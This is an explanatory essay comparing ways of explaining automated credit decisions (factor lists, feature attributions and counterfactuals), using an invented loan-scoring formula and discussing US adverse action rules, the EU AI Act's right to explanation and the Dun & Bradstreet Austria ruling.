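# Explaining AI decisions: factor lists, feature attribution and counterfactuals compared

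## A loan decision to be explained

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on methods for giving people reasons for what an AI system does. The standard examples are decisions about people that a computer makes or helps to make, such as whether to grant a loan or whom to invite to a job interview. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) define an explanation broadly, as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or to the process behind it. Under this definition, a bank could explain a refused loan by listing the factors that counted, giving each factor a number for its share in the result, or naming a change in the applicant's circumstances that would have led to a different answer. An applicant who receives one of these explanations generally cannot work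 out the others from it.

Lending is a convenient setting for comparing these kinds of explanation because lenders have long scored applicants numerically, and the arithmetic can be simple enough to follow. Credit scoring began in the late 1950s at large retail stores and finance companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong increase in AI use among European banks between 2023 and 2024, with credit scoring among the uses. The European Central Bank (ECB) noted in November 2025 that AI models for credit scoring mostly support human decision-makers, though banks sometimes automate small retail loans. It also found that banks do not yet agree on what explainability means.

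### From features to a decision

A feature is one input a model receives about a case, such as income. A factor is a feature, or group of features, described in words a person recognises.

Analysts build a scoring model from data on past borrowers whose outcomes they know. The Federal Reserve describes the usual procedure for scores built from credit records. Analysts record each borrower's features at one date and check who had fallen behind or defaulted 18 to 24 months later. Because bad loans are scarce, a traditional rule of thumb for default models is to include at least 1,500 of them in the sample. The analysts then divide continuous features into ranges, such as using less than 50 percent of one's credit limit, 50 to 90 percent, or more than 90 percent. They use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how each range relates to the odds of repayment. They assign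 points to each range, and an applicant's score is the sum of their points.

A typical model keeps only eight to fifteen of the hundreds of features analysts could construct, partly because so many of them overlap. A feature that predicts default well by itself may add very little once other features are in the model. When someone uses the points to find reasons for a decision, a low weight therefore does not show that what the feature measures is unimportant in a borrower's life.

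To turn a score into a decision, the lender applies a threshold, a cut-off between yes and no. Each lender picks its own threshold according to its business strategy, so two lenders can reach opposite decisions on the same score. The score also doesn't determine what a borrower will do. The Federal Reserve cites figures from Fair Isaac, the company behind the widely used FICO score, showing that among people who got credit despite scores below 520, about 40 percent of new accounts later developed serious problems, compared with less than 1 percent for people with scores of 760 or above.

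Scoring also changed the reasons for refusal. Loan officers who judged applications by hand often set separate requirements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and could reject an application at the first one it failed, so the reason was a single item. In a scoring system, strength in one area can offset weakness in another. These decisions are hard to explain mostly because a refused applicant usually has several features that could each have been better, and no single one is the reason.

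### Ana and Ben

A small invented model is enough to show the problem. It has three features, with money in thousands:

**score = 50 + half the income − debt − 5 for each missed payment, and a further 5 off for each missed payment when debt is above 15**

The lender approves at 50 or more. Ana has an income of 40, a debt of 20 and one missed payment. Ben's file is the same except that his debt is 30.

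- Ana: 50 + 20 − 20 − 5 − 5 = 40
- Ben: 50 + 20 − 30 − 5 − 5 = 30

The lender refuses both. Ana is 10 points short and Ben 20.

Because of the formula's last clause, a missed payment lowers Ana's score by ten points but lowers the score of an applicant with a debt of 10 by five, so it has no single weight in this model. A plain points table has no such rule, but real systems get similar effects by other means. At the time of the Federal Reserve's report, Fair Isaac calculated its Classic FICO score with ten separate scorecards for different groups of borrowers, and weights generally differ between scorecards. Such interactions are much more extensive in newer models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, describes neural networks in which thousands of parameters interact in non-linear ways.

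A global explanation covers how a model behaves across all applicants, while a local explanation covers one decision. For Ana's lender, the formula is the global explanation and the line of arithmetic next to her name is the local one. Phillips and colleagues make the same point about logistic regression, where the weights explain every case and anyone can apply them to one person's data to explain that person's result. This only works while the formula is short. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can take in about seven rules at most, which is fewer than the number of features in an ordinary credit score. If a model is too large to read, somebody has to produce the explanation afterwards by a separate method, and that explanation may not be right.

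A local explanation for one applicant may also be wrong for another. If Ana learns that her missed payment lowered her score by ten points and tells a friend with a debt of 10 to expect the same, she misinforms him. Developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe, while customers who ask about a credit decision need local ones.

For Ana's refusal, the lender could give any of these:

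- **A factor list:** the lender tells Ana that her income, her debt and her missed payment counted, without the rule that combines them.
- **A feature attribution:** the lender gives each of the three a number for its share in her score, measured against some reference case and often computed as a Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all orders of adding the features.
- **A counterfactual explanation:** the lender names a change to her inputs, such as a particular lower debt, with which it would have approved the loan.

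### Faithful, plausible, useful

Suppose the lender writes to Ana that she asked for too large a loan for her income. Most people would accept that explanation, but it is false because the formula doesn't use the size of the loan.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, name two properties of explanations that diverge in this letter. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They were writing about software that processes language, but the distinction applies equally to lending. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge mistakes it for the model's reasoning. This may be the worst case, because a clumsy explanation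 would at least have given the judge a reason to look again.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation seems right, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, each of which rests on an assumption about how models work. Two common assumptions fail for Ana's lender. The first is that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, so a method that explains near-identical cases differently must be unfaithful. Suppose two applicants each have an income of 20 and one missed payment, but their debts are 15 and 16. They score 40 and 34, and the lender refuses both. The missed payment lowers the score by five points in one case and ten in the other, so a faithful explanation should differ between them. The second assumption is that each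 input contributes independently of the rest. This fails because the effect of a missed payment depends on the debt. Jacovi and Goldberg set out these assumptions without endorsing them.

The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the various tests may capture different aspects of it and their results can change with the task and the model. These tests are unnecessary when the lender's formula is one line long, because anyone can compare an explanation with the formula and see where they differ. This is the main advantage of using an invented lender instead of a real one.

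An explanation that is simpler than the process it describes leaves out information, so it must depart from that process to some degree. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, rather than ask whether it is faithful.

Usefulness, meaning whether an explanation helps a given reader do what that reader is trying to do, is a separate matter again. An explanation can be useful without being even roughly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached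 its answers.

Explanations are also often accurate but unhelpful, such as "Your score was 40 and we approve at 50", which gives Ana nothing she can use. Phillips and colleagues set out separate principles that an explanation should be "meaningful" to its audience and that it should be accurate. They also distinguish both from the accuracy of the decision itself. If Ana would have repaid the loan, the refusal was a mistake, but an explanation can still accurately describe how the lender reached it.

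Which explanation is suitable depends heavily on who will read it. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) identifies four audiences: data scientists who want to improve the model, the human operator who oversees it, the people its decisions affect, and the regulator, judge or auditor who examines it afterwards. With Ana's lender, an auditor would want the whole formula, to work out what happens to any applicant. A loan officer who can overrule the model needs some sign that this might be a case to overrule. Ana needs information about her own file. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) similarly contrasts an organisation, which wants to know whether a system will inform its staff and cut costs, with affected people, who want to know whether it discriminates. The setting matters even within one audience, and *Beware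 of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) treats context as a key factor in which explanation is suitable.

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied what laypeople ask about an algorithm when nobody has chosen the information for them. They interviewed 24 people, recruited through a job agency and an apartment complex where mainly retirees lived. Each participant heard about either an algorithm that predicts job prospects or a health-monitoring wristband for elderly patients, asked a researcher questions, and decided whether the system should be used. Those who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. Participants grew more confident after the answers but had trouble judging how much they had understood. The study was small, involved no loans, and asked people to judge a system before it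 was used, so it is weak evidence of what a refused borrower would ask. It does suggest that even a faithful account of the model's inner workings would miss part of what worried people want to know.

### What Ana might ask

**Was the data right?** The missed payment may not be Ana's. Credit-reporting agencies have to match incoming reports to individuals, and the Federal Reserve notes that reports may arrive with a missing or wrong Social Security number, or under a former name or address. If the payment is someone else's, every explanation of the model's output could be faithful even though the refusal rested on the wrong person's history. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a similar case in which a bank turns down a mortgage applicant over a debt-to-income ratio that may come from a clerical error or outdated records. An explanation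 might expose the error, but they think, and it seems right, that it is far more reliable for the bank to show applicants the data it holds and ask whether it is correct.

**Was the ground lawful?** US lenders may not use race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex or marital status in a credit score, and may use age only in restricted ways. None of these is in the formula, which rules out direct use. But a permitted feature can stand in for a forbidden one, as postcodes can for race in segregated areas, and Ana cannot detect that from her own file. Huang and Grote therefore distinguish justifying a model's use on everyone, which they leave largely to experts, from contesting the decision in one person's case. To contest hers, Ana needs information that gives her a basis for demanding that the lender revoke it. Huang and Grote require evidence strong enough to trigger a review.

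**What would have changed the result?** If Ana means to apply again, she wants recourse, meaning something she can do to change the decision. Only features within her power help with that, so her debt is relevant and her age is not. For contesting a refusal, features she cannot change tend to be more useful, since the features a lender may not use are mostly ones that people cannot easily change. Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual explanation cannot be expected to serve both purposes. Recourse also assumes that the original decision was sound. If the missed payment on Ana's file belongs to a stranger, advice to pay down her debt would have her fix the wrong problem.

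## What a factor list is and where it is used

Ana's lender could fit a factor list on a postcard: income, debt, missed payments, and nothing about how they combine. Lists differ in how much they add to the names:

- **Bare:** the lender names the factors in no particular order.
- **Ranked:** the lender puts them in order of importance, such as debt first, then missed payments, then income.
- **Signed:** the lender adds which way each factor pushed, such as that debt and missed payments lowered Ana's score and income raised it.

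A factor list can be both ranked and signed. If the lender gives a number for each factor's share, the explanation becomes a feature attribution rather than a list. Ranking factors requires some measure of their importance, so there is usually a calculation behind a ranked list, even if the applicant never sees it.

Whether a factor counts for or against an applicant can depend on what it is compared with. Ana's income added 20 points to her score, but if most applicants earn more than she does, the lender could also fairly name her income as a reason for refusing her.

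The timing of the list also matters. A lender can report the factors behind one applicant's decision afterward, or publish a standing list in advance that covers all applicants. A standing list may include factors that made no difference in a given case. For example, a refused applicant who has never missed a payment learns from the list that the lender considers missed payments, even though they had nothing to do with the refusal.

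### The US credit denial notice

American lenders have to report factors after a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, explains how to comply in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them.

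The lender must disclose the "principal reasons". Regulation B sets no required or maximum number, but the CFPB advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

The reasons must also accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". This is a legal demand for faithfulness, and the CFPB applies it in some detail:

- If a lender refuses an application because of a score, it may name only factors in the scoring system, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
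- If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then says no, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even where the score used the same factors.
- If the score falls in a grey band and an officer decides, the reasons must come from both stages.
- If one item triggers an automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must name that item.
- If some information is missing but the lender had enough to decide, it can't give "incomplete application" as the reason.

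The commentary sets a much lower standard for what the applicant must be told about each factor. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Ana's notice could therefore consist of the words "debt" and "missed payments".

Every item on such a notice counted against the applicant, but the notice need not show whether the applicant's value was too high or too low. Ana can guess which it was for debt. It is harder to guess for "age of automobile", another of the CFPB's examples. A lender must disclose that factor if it was an actual reason, even when its connection with repayment is unclear to the applicant. A reader could be left wondering whether the car was too old or too new.

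### How a lender picks the reasons

When Ana's lender refuses her, all three features have gone into her score. Some method has to pick out the principal ones. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average:

1. Find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score.
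2. Find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants.

A lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

Suppose that applicants who only just passed had an average score of 51, and that the average over all applicants was 59. With some invented averages for the separate factors, Ana's 40 points compare as follows:

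| Factor | Ana's points | Average, just passed | Ana's shortfall | Average, all applicants | Ana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 18 | none (2 above) | 28 | 8 |
| Debt | −20 | −13 | 7 | −16 | 4 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −4 | 6 | −3 | 7 |

If the lender names two reasons, the first method gives debt and missed payments, while the second gives income and missed payments. Both notices would comply and accurately describe what the system scored, but one would draw Ana's attention to her debt and the other to her salary. The first method seems better suited to someone asking why she fell short, because it compares her with people who barely passed, while the second compares her with many who passed easily. Feature attribution also depends on the choice of reference case.

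Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points, as it does in a plain points table. But in Ana's formula, five of the points she lost come from having a missed payment and a high debt together. The table above assigns them to missed payments, but the lender could just as reasonably have assigned them to debt. A large machine-learning model has no points table, so the lender must first estimate each factor's effect with a separate method.

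CFPB examiners reported that car-loan lenders had not validated the accuracy of their processes for selecting reasons, according to Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month*, a law firm's review of 2025. The examiners told institutions to test and validate those methods, LexBlog reported. The reasons given in the lenders' notices may still have been accurate.

### Key factors behind a credit score

A refused applicant may receive a second list. Many lenders buy a credit score from another company, and if a lender used one in refusing an applicant, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose it. The disclosure includes up to four "key factors" that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries into the applicant's credit report.

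Key factors explain the credit score the lender bought, while principal reasons explain the lender's decision, which may also rest on information the score never used. For example, US credit reports do not normally include income, so income would not appear among the key factors even if it was the main reason for the refusal. The CFPB therefore states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons. Telling an applicant that a credit report played a part does not satisfy it either. If the lender refused the loan because the report showed overdue debts, it has to name the overdue debts.

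### Federal guidance on AI models

Regulation B took its basic shape when scoring systems were simple. Between 2022 and 2025, the CFPB had separate guidance on applying the duty to complex models. Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, dealt with lenders who could not explain their own systems. The ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported the agency's position that a lender could not excuse itself because its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand".

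The second circular, 2023-03, concerned the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notices. The CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on that checklist when the sample reasons did not accurately or specifically identify why they had refused someone. DS News, a mortgage trade outlet, explained that models increasingly drew on large datasets, some perhaps harvested from consumer surveillance, so people might be refused for reasons they would not think relevant to their finances. In *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024), the law firm Skadden argued that the circular went further than the sample forms, pointing out that no reason on them is as specific as the location of a business, one of the details the circular mentions.

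The CFPB has withdrawn both. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a law firm's list last updated in April 2026, dates both withdrawals to 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents that the CFPB withdrew together, a total reached by adding up the categories on its *Regulations and policy* page. A month earlier, the acting director, Russell Vought, had ordered a review of all the agency's past guidance.

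A trade report suggests that the CFPB has since reversed course. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, wrote that on 5 May 2026 the agency issued a "Circular 2026-03", under which lenders using machine-learning models must still give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's own pages do not confirm this. Its policy page lists changes to Regulation B from 22 April and 1 May 2026 among its recent actions, but no circular. In early December, the CFPB's log of its publications, *Recent updates*, listed no circulars for 2026, although the number implies that two came before this one.

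Liput's description closely matches Circular 2022-03, including the last two digits of its number, so he most likely misdated the withdrawn document. This isn't certain, because the compliance-software company Ncontracts reported that the CFPB began removing thousands of pages from its website in May 2026, which makes a missing page weaker evidence than usual. Until a copy turns up, it is safest to assume that no current CFPB circular deals with AI and denial notices.

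This probably changes less than it seems to, because the commentary is still in place and has no exception for complicated models. A lender that can't tell which factors its model scored can't describe them accurately. Lenders no longer have the agency's explicit statement on this point or its view of how specific a reason must be, and they may reasonably expect less enforcement.

### The right to explanation in the EU AI Act

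European law is broader. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output. It covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

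Someone in that position can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements". American notices need not cover the system's role. With this explanation, Ana could learn whether the score settled her case or a loan officer merely looked at it. The "main elements" are closer to principal reasons and could naturally be read as a short factor list, but Article 86(1) specifies neither how many elements to give nor how to choose them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar right under data protection law in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

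It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments run in order and skip from Article 77 to Article 95, so they leave the wording of Article 86 unchanged, but they do change the timetable. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, shows that the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, while the main rules for high-risk systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, also gives August 2026 as the start date for everything the amendments did not postpone. That includes Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so the right is in force if the article is read alone.

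But Article 86 only covers high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that until December 2027 no Annex III system counts as high-risk, so the right does not yet apply. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly (public authorities have an exception with a later date). A bank that keeps its existing scoring model unchanged may therefore stay outside Article 86 even after 2027. A borrower refused a loan today could cite the article but would struggle to rely on it.

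### Lists published in advance

EU law requires a standing list of factors for recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what people see on an online platform. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of these systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must include at least the criteria that matter most in determining what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options users have to influence the parameters. If users can choose between several ways of ordering content, the platform must let them switch at any time.

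This requires more than Regulation B in that a platform has to explain why some criteria matter more than others, but it does not require an explanation of each recommendation. A video service could comply by saying that it relies mainly on what a user has watched and what similar users liked, and the user would still not know which of these led to a particular video. That explanation would be too general for a refused borrower, but it is a sensible compromise for a feed that involves thousands of small choices a day, since hardly anyone would read a notice about each one.

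AI developers also publish standing lists of factors. The constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026 describes how the company wants them to behave and why. It lists factors to consider when a request could lead to harm, including how likely the harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, how much the model's help adds to what is freely available, and whether those at risk have consented. Anthropic does not give these factors numerical weights, but asks the model to use judgement in weighing them against the benefits of helping.

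This list differs from a list of main parameters as an explanation. A platform that lists its parameters is describing software it has built, so the description is false if the software ignores one of them. Anthropic is setting out what its model ought to weigh. If the model gives no weight to consent in some case, the document is still an accurate statement of what Anthropic wanted, and the fault is in the model's behaviour. A user whose request Claude turns down can learn from the constitution what kinds of reasons Anthropic considers good ones. To find out which considerations influenced the model, someone would have to study its choices.

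### What lists do well

A factor list is good at exposing wrong data. If "missed payments" appears on Ana's notice and she has never missed one, she knows that something is wrong and roughly where to look, without needing weights or a formula. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (November 2026) noted that under American law, when a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. Ana then knows whom to ask for a correction. She can still miss a mistake if the factor looks plausible, for example if the lender has recorded a real debt at twice its size.

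Factor lists can also expose forbidden grounds. If a lender gave marital status as a reason, the applicant could complain without statistics. Few lenders would list a forbidden factor, so a more realistic worry is a permitted factor that stands in for one. PYMNTS reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as such proxies. Naming the factor on a notice at least gives an applicant or a lawyer something to investigate. In the United States, however, the CFPB's April 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group without intent to discriminate. The amended regulation took effect on 21 July 2026, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. Someone who finds that a listed factor mostly hurts one ethnic group therefore has a weaker case under Regulation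 B than before, unless there is evidence of intent.

A factor list is also useful because it is short. Four items fit in a letter, and a person can keep them in mind while going through their own records. Short claims are easy for an auditor to test, too. If a lender lists loan size as a factor, an auditor with access to the model can vary the loan size, hold everything else fixed and see whether any score changes. With Ana's formula, no score would change, so the auditor would know that the list was false.

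A bare list also stays true in cases where more precise statements do not. Ana's figure of ten points for a missed payment would mislead her friend with the smaller debt, but if she told him only that this lender counts missed payments, she would be right.

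## What a factor list leaves out

Ana was right to tell her friend that this lender counts missed payments, but the same is true for almost any applicant, including Ben, whose debt is 30 instead of 20. The lender used income, debt and missed payments in both cases, so Ana and Ben receive the same list. Ranking the factors may not distinguish Ana from Ben either. If the lender compares each of them with applicants who only just passed, debt comes first for both and missed payments second.

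Their positions are quite different, though:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Factors on the list | Income, debt, missed payments | Income, debt, missed payments |
| Score (50 needed) | 40 | 30 |
| Score without the missed payment | 50 | 40 |
| Cut in debt needed for approval | 5 | 15 |
| Income needed for approval | 60 | 80 |

Suppose the missed payment on each file is a clerical error. Ana should dispute it straight away, because the correction alone would get her the loan. The lender would still refuse Ben even if he won the same dispute. Neither of them can tell from the list whether a correction would change the decision.

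The list even fits applicants whom the lender approves. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and one missed payment scores 55 and gets the loan based on the same three factors. The lender's rule is a mathematical function, and the list gives its inputs but not how the rule combines them. Many other rules could use the same inputs, including one that rewards debt.

### The argument against bare lists

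The case against giving people only a list has three premises:

1. An explanation is useful to a reader only if it answers the reader's question.
2. Most questions about a decision turn on how the factors combined.
3. A bare list does not show how the factors combined.

If all three are true, a bare list is useless for most of the questions people have about decisions.

The word "only" is the weak point of premise 1. Ana may have no question until she sees on the list a missed payment that isn't hers. Requiring a list may also do some good that no applicant notices, because a lender that has to name its factors must first find out what they are. Premise 1 is more plausible if it covers only readers who already want to understand a decision or respond to it. But Ana becomes such a reader once she spots the missed payment, because she will then want to know how much it mattered.

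The best objection to premise 2 is that some questions need only the list, such as whether the lender used my age or looked at my neighbours' debts. "Most" is also an empirical claim, and there is little evidence for it. The worried participants in the interviews by Schmude and colleagues asked about intentions, which they could not have learned from a list or a formula. Still, once people know that a factor counted, what they should do about it usually depends on the other factors, as it does for Ben. Premise 2 is therefore better supported as a claim about what to do next than about everything people ask.

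As for premise 3, readers can often supply part of the missing rule themselves. An applicant who reads "debt" on a refusal will assume they owed too much. Some rules are also simple enough for the list to convey completely. If a lender refuses everyone with a bankruptcy, the word "bankruptcy" fully explains the refusal. Scoring systems rarely use rules that simple. Readers may be able to infer the direction of a familiar factor's effect from common sense, but not its size, and experiments can test how often they guess wrong.

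The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that a bare list of factors can alert people to a problem with a decision but seldom lets them work out whether fixing the problem would change the outcome.

### Six omissions

A list of factors without plus or minus signs doesn't show whether each factor raised or lowered the result. This matters most when the direction is ambiguous, as with the age of a car. The consumer's own age is also ambiguous, and PwC Legal includes it among the twelve factors in the new score from SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau.

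A factor list also omits how much each factor mattered. Ana's debt took 20 points off her score and her missed payment took off 10. If the missed payment had taken off only one point, the list would look the same, but Ana would have little reason to dispute that payment. Ranking the factors would help only slightly, since debt would come first in either case.

Without the threshold, applicants can't tell how close they came. Someone who scored 49 and someone who scored 5 can receive identical lists. A score without a threshold can also mislead. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a loan applicant whom SCHUFA scored at 85.96 percent. The score fell into a category called "significantly increased to high risk", even though it looks good, and the bank turned her down.

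Interaction between factors is harder to convey, because adding a number to each factor doesn't reveal it. Removing the missed payment would raise Ana's score by 10 points, and so would cutting her debt from 20 to 15. Doing both would raise it by 15 points, not 20, because each 10-point gain includes removing the same 5-point penalty for having a missed payment and high debt together.

Lists can also leave out factors, or hide them under another name. A notice of principal reasons omits the minor ones by design, so an applicant who doesn't see "age" on it cannot conclude that the lender ignored age. A listed factor may also be calculated from features the customer wouldn't expect. Someone who reads "creditworthiness" on a list, for example, would probably look for an unpaid bill. *Data voodoo* (2021), by the privacy campaign group noyb, describes a person who could not get an electricity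 contract because of supposedly poor creditworthiness. The credit agency CRIF had no record of this person. According to the Austrian data protection authority, CRIF had calculated the "creditworthiness" only from an address, a gender, a name and a date of birth.

Finally, a list omits the reason for using each factor. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a judgment by a German regional court, a credit agency defended counting a person's previous addresses by arguing that creditors often cannot reach people who move frequently, or that such people default. Someone who moves every year for work and always gives creditors her new address could reply that this reason doesn't apply to her. She couldn't make that argument if she were told only that "previous addresses" was a factor. Sometimes a lender's only reason is that a factor predicted default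 in past data, and it would help applicants to know that too.

### Decisions without fixed weights

In the examples so far, the lender had a rule it could have disclosed. A loan officer who decides by judgement may not have one. She might overlook Ana's missed payment if Ana was in hospital that month, but hold it against Ana if Ana's debt has been rising ever since. She might even count it in Ana's favour if Ana mentioned it before anyone asked. Holism about reasons is the philosophical view that how strongly a consideration counts, and even in which direction, can depend on the other considerations present. Something similar applies to a language model whose developer asks it to weigh considerations without assigning them numerical weights, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution.

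Defenders of factor lists can reasonably argue that an explanation isn't faulty for omitting weights that don't exist. If the officer said that the missed payment made up 30 percent of her decision, she would be inventing the figure. A list might then be the most precise statement she could honestly make.

But the officer can say more than that without using numbers. She could tell Ana, "I would have overlooked the missed payment if your debt had been falling." This shows how two factors combined in Ana's case, and Ana can respond to it, perhaps with a more recent bank statement. The officer can explain how this missed payment affected the decision even if she can't state a general rule for missed payments.

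An outsider could try to fill the gap by estimating average weights from many past decisions, but accurate averages may still mislead. Even in the invented formula, if half of all missed payments belong to people with debts above 15, the average deduction is 7.5 points, although each missed payment deducts either five or ten. When an officer decides by judgement, the same factor can also count for some people and against others, so its average weight could be close to zero although it decides many cases.

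Inconsistency is a more serious difficulty. If the officer would have approved the same file on another day, there may be no definite answer to what would have changed her mind, only changes that would have made approval more or less likely. Researchers can measure inconsistency in software by submitting the same file many times, but they can't easily do this with an officer, who would remember the file. An honest explanation of such a decision would include the fact that it could have gone the other way.

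### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

European courts have had to decide what companies owe people beyond a list of factors. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading interpretation of that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

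The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, called CK in the judgment, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness insufficient in an automated assessment. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting" in the calculation.

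In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand how the agency had arrived at its prediction. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so, saying the agency had met its obligation, even though the agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling. She then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which saw clear signs that the information was also false. The score the agency had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to afford €10 a month.

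"Equal weighting" means very little unless the reader also knows the scale, even though it appears to add the weights to a bare list. Suppose a formula subtracts one point for each thousand of debt and one point for each missed payment. The weights are equal, but Ana would lose 20 points for her debt and one for her missed payment. CK was told neither the scale nor the values the agency had assigned to her, so she could not have reconstructed any score.

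The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least the following:

- the personal data that the agency had processed to form each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* classifies the formula as a global explanation and distinguishes it from disclosing one person's values.

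The Court of Justice started from the purpose of the right instead of adopting the expert's list. The right is meant to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. The Court therefore held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. However complex the calculation was, the agency had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

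The Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For Ana, the lender could say that it would have approved her with a debt of 15. This is slightly at odds with the main requirement, because a lender can make such a statement without describing any procedure.

There is some doubt about how far beyond a factor list companies must go. The Court cited earlier guidance that companies should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision "or the criteria relied on". It also said that the explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used. A company could read either passage to mean that a list is enough. But the Court also held that the agency had to explain why CK's actual profiling differed from the result the agency had attributed to equal weighting, which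 counts against that reading. If the same data went into both, no list of the data could explain the difference. An American notice that did no more than Regulation B requires would probably not meet the Court's standard either.

The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

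### How courts and regulators have applied it

Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade body. It warned that a general description of their methods would probably not be enough, that answers must concern the individual's own case, and that it could fine companies that did not comply.

In September 2025 the same authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it about a minute later because of the agency's score, with no human involved. The authority ordered a comprehensible explanation and barred the agency from scoring the customer for such decisions without his consent, though noyb (2025), which represented him, expected an appeal.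 The same month, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. datenschutz notizen reports that the company had sent boilerplate answers to people whose credit card applications it had automatically rejected.

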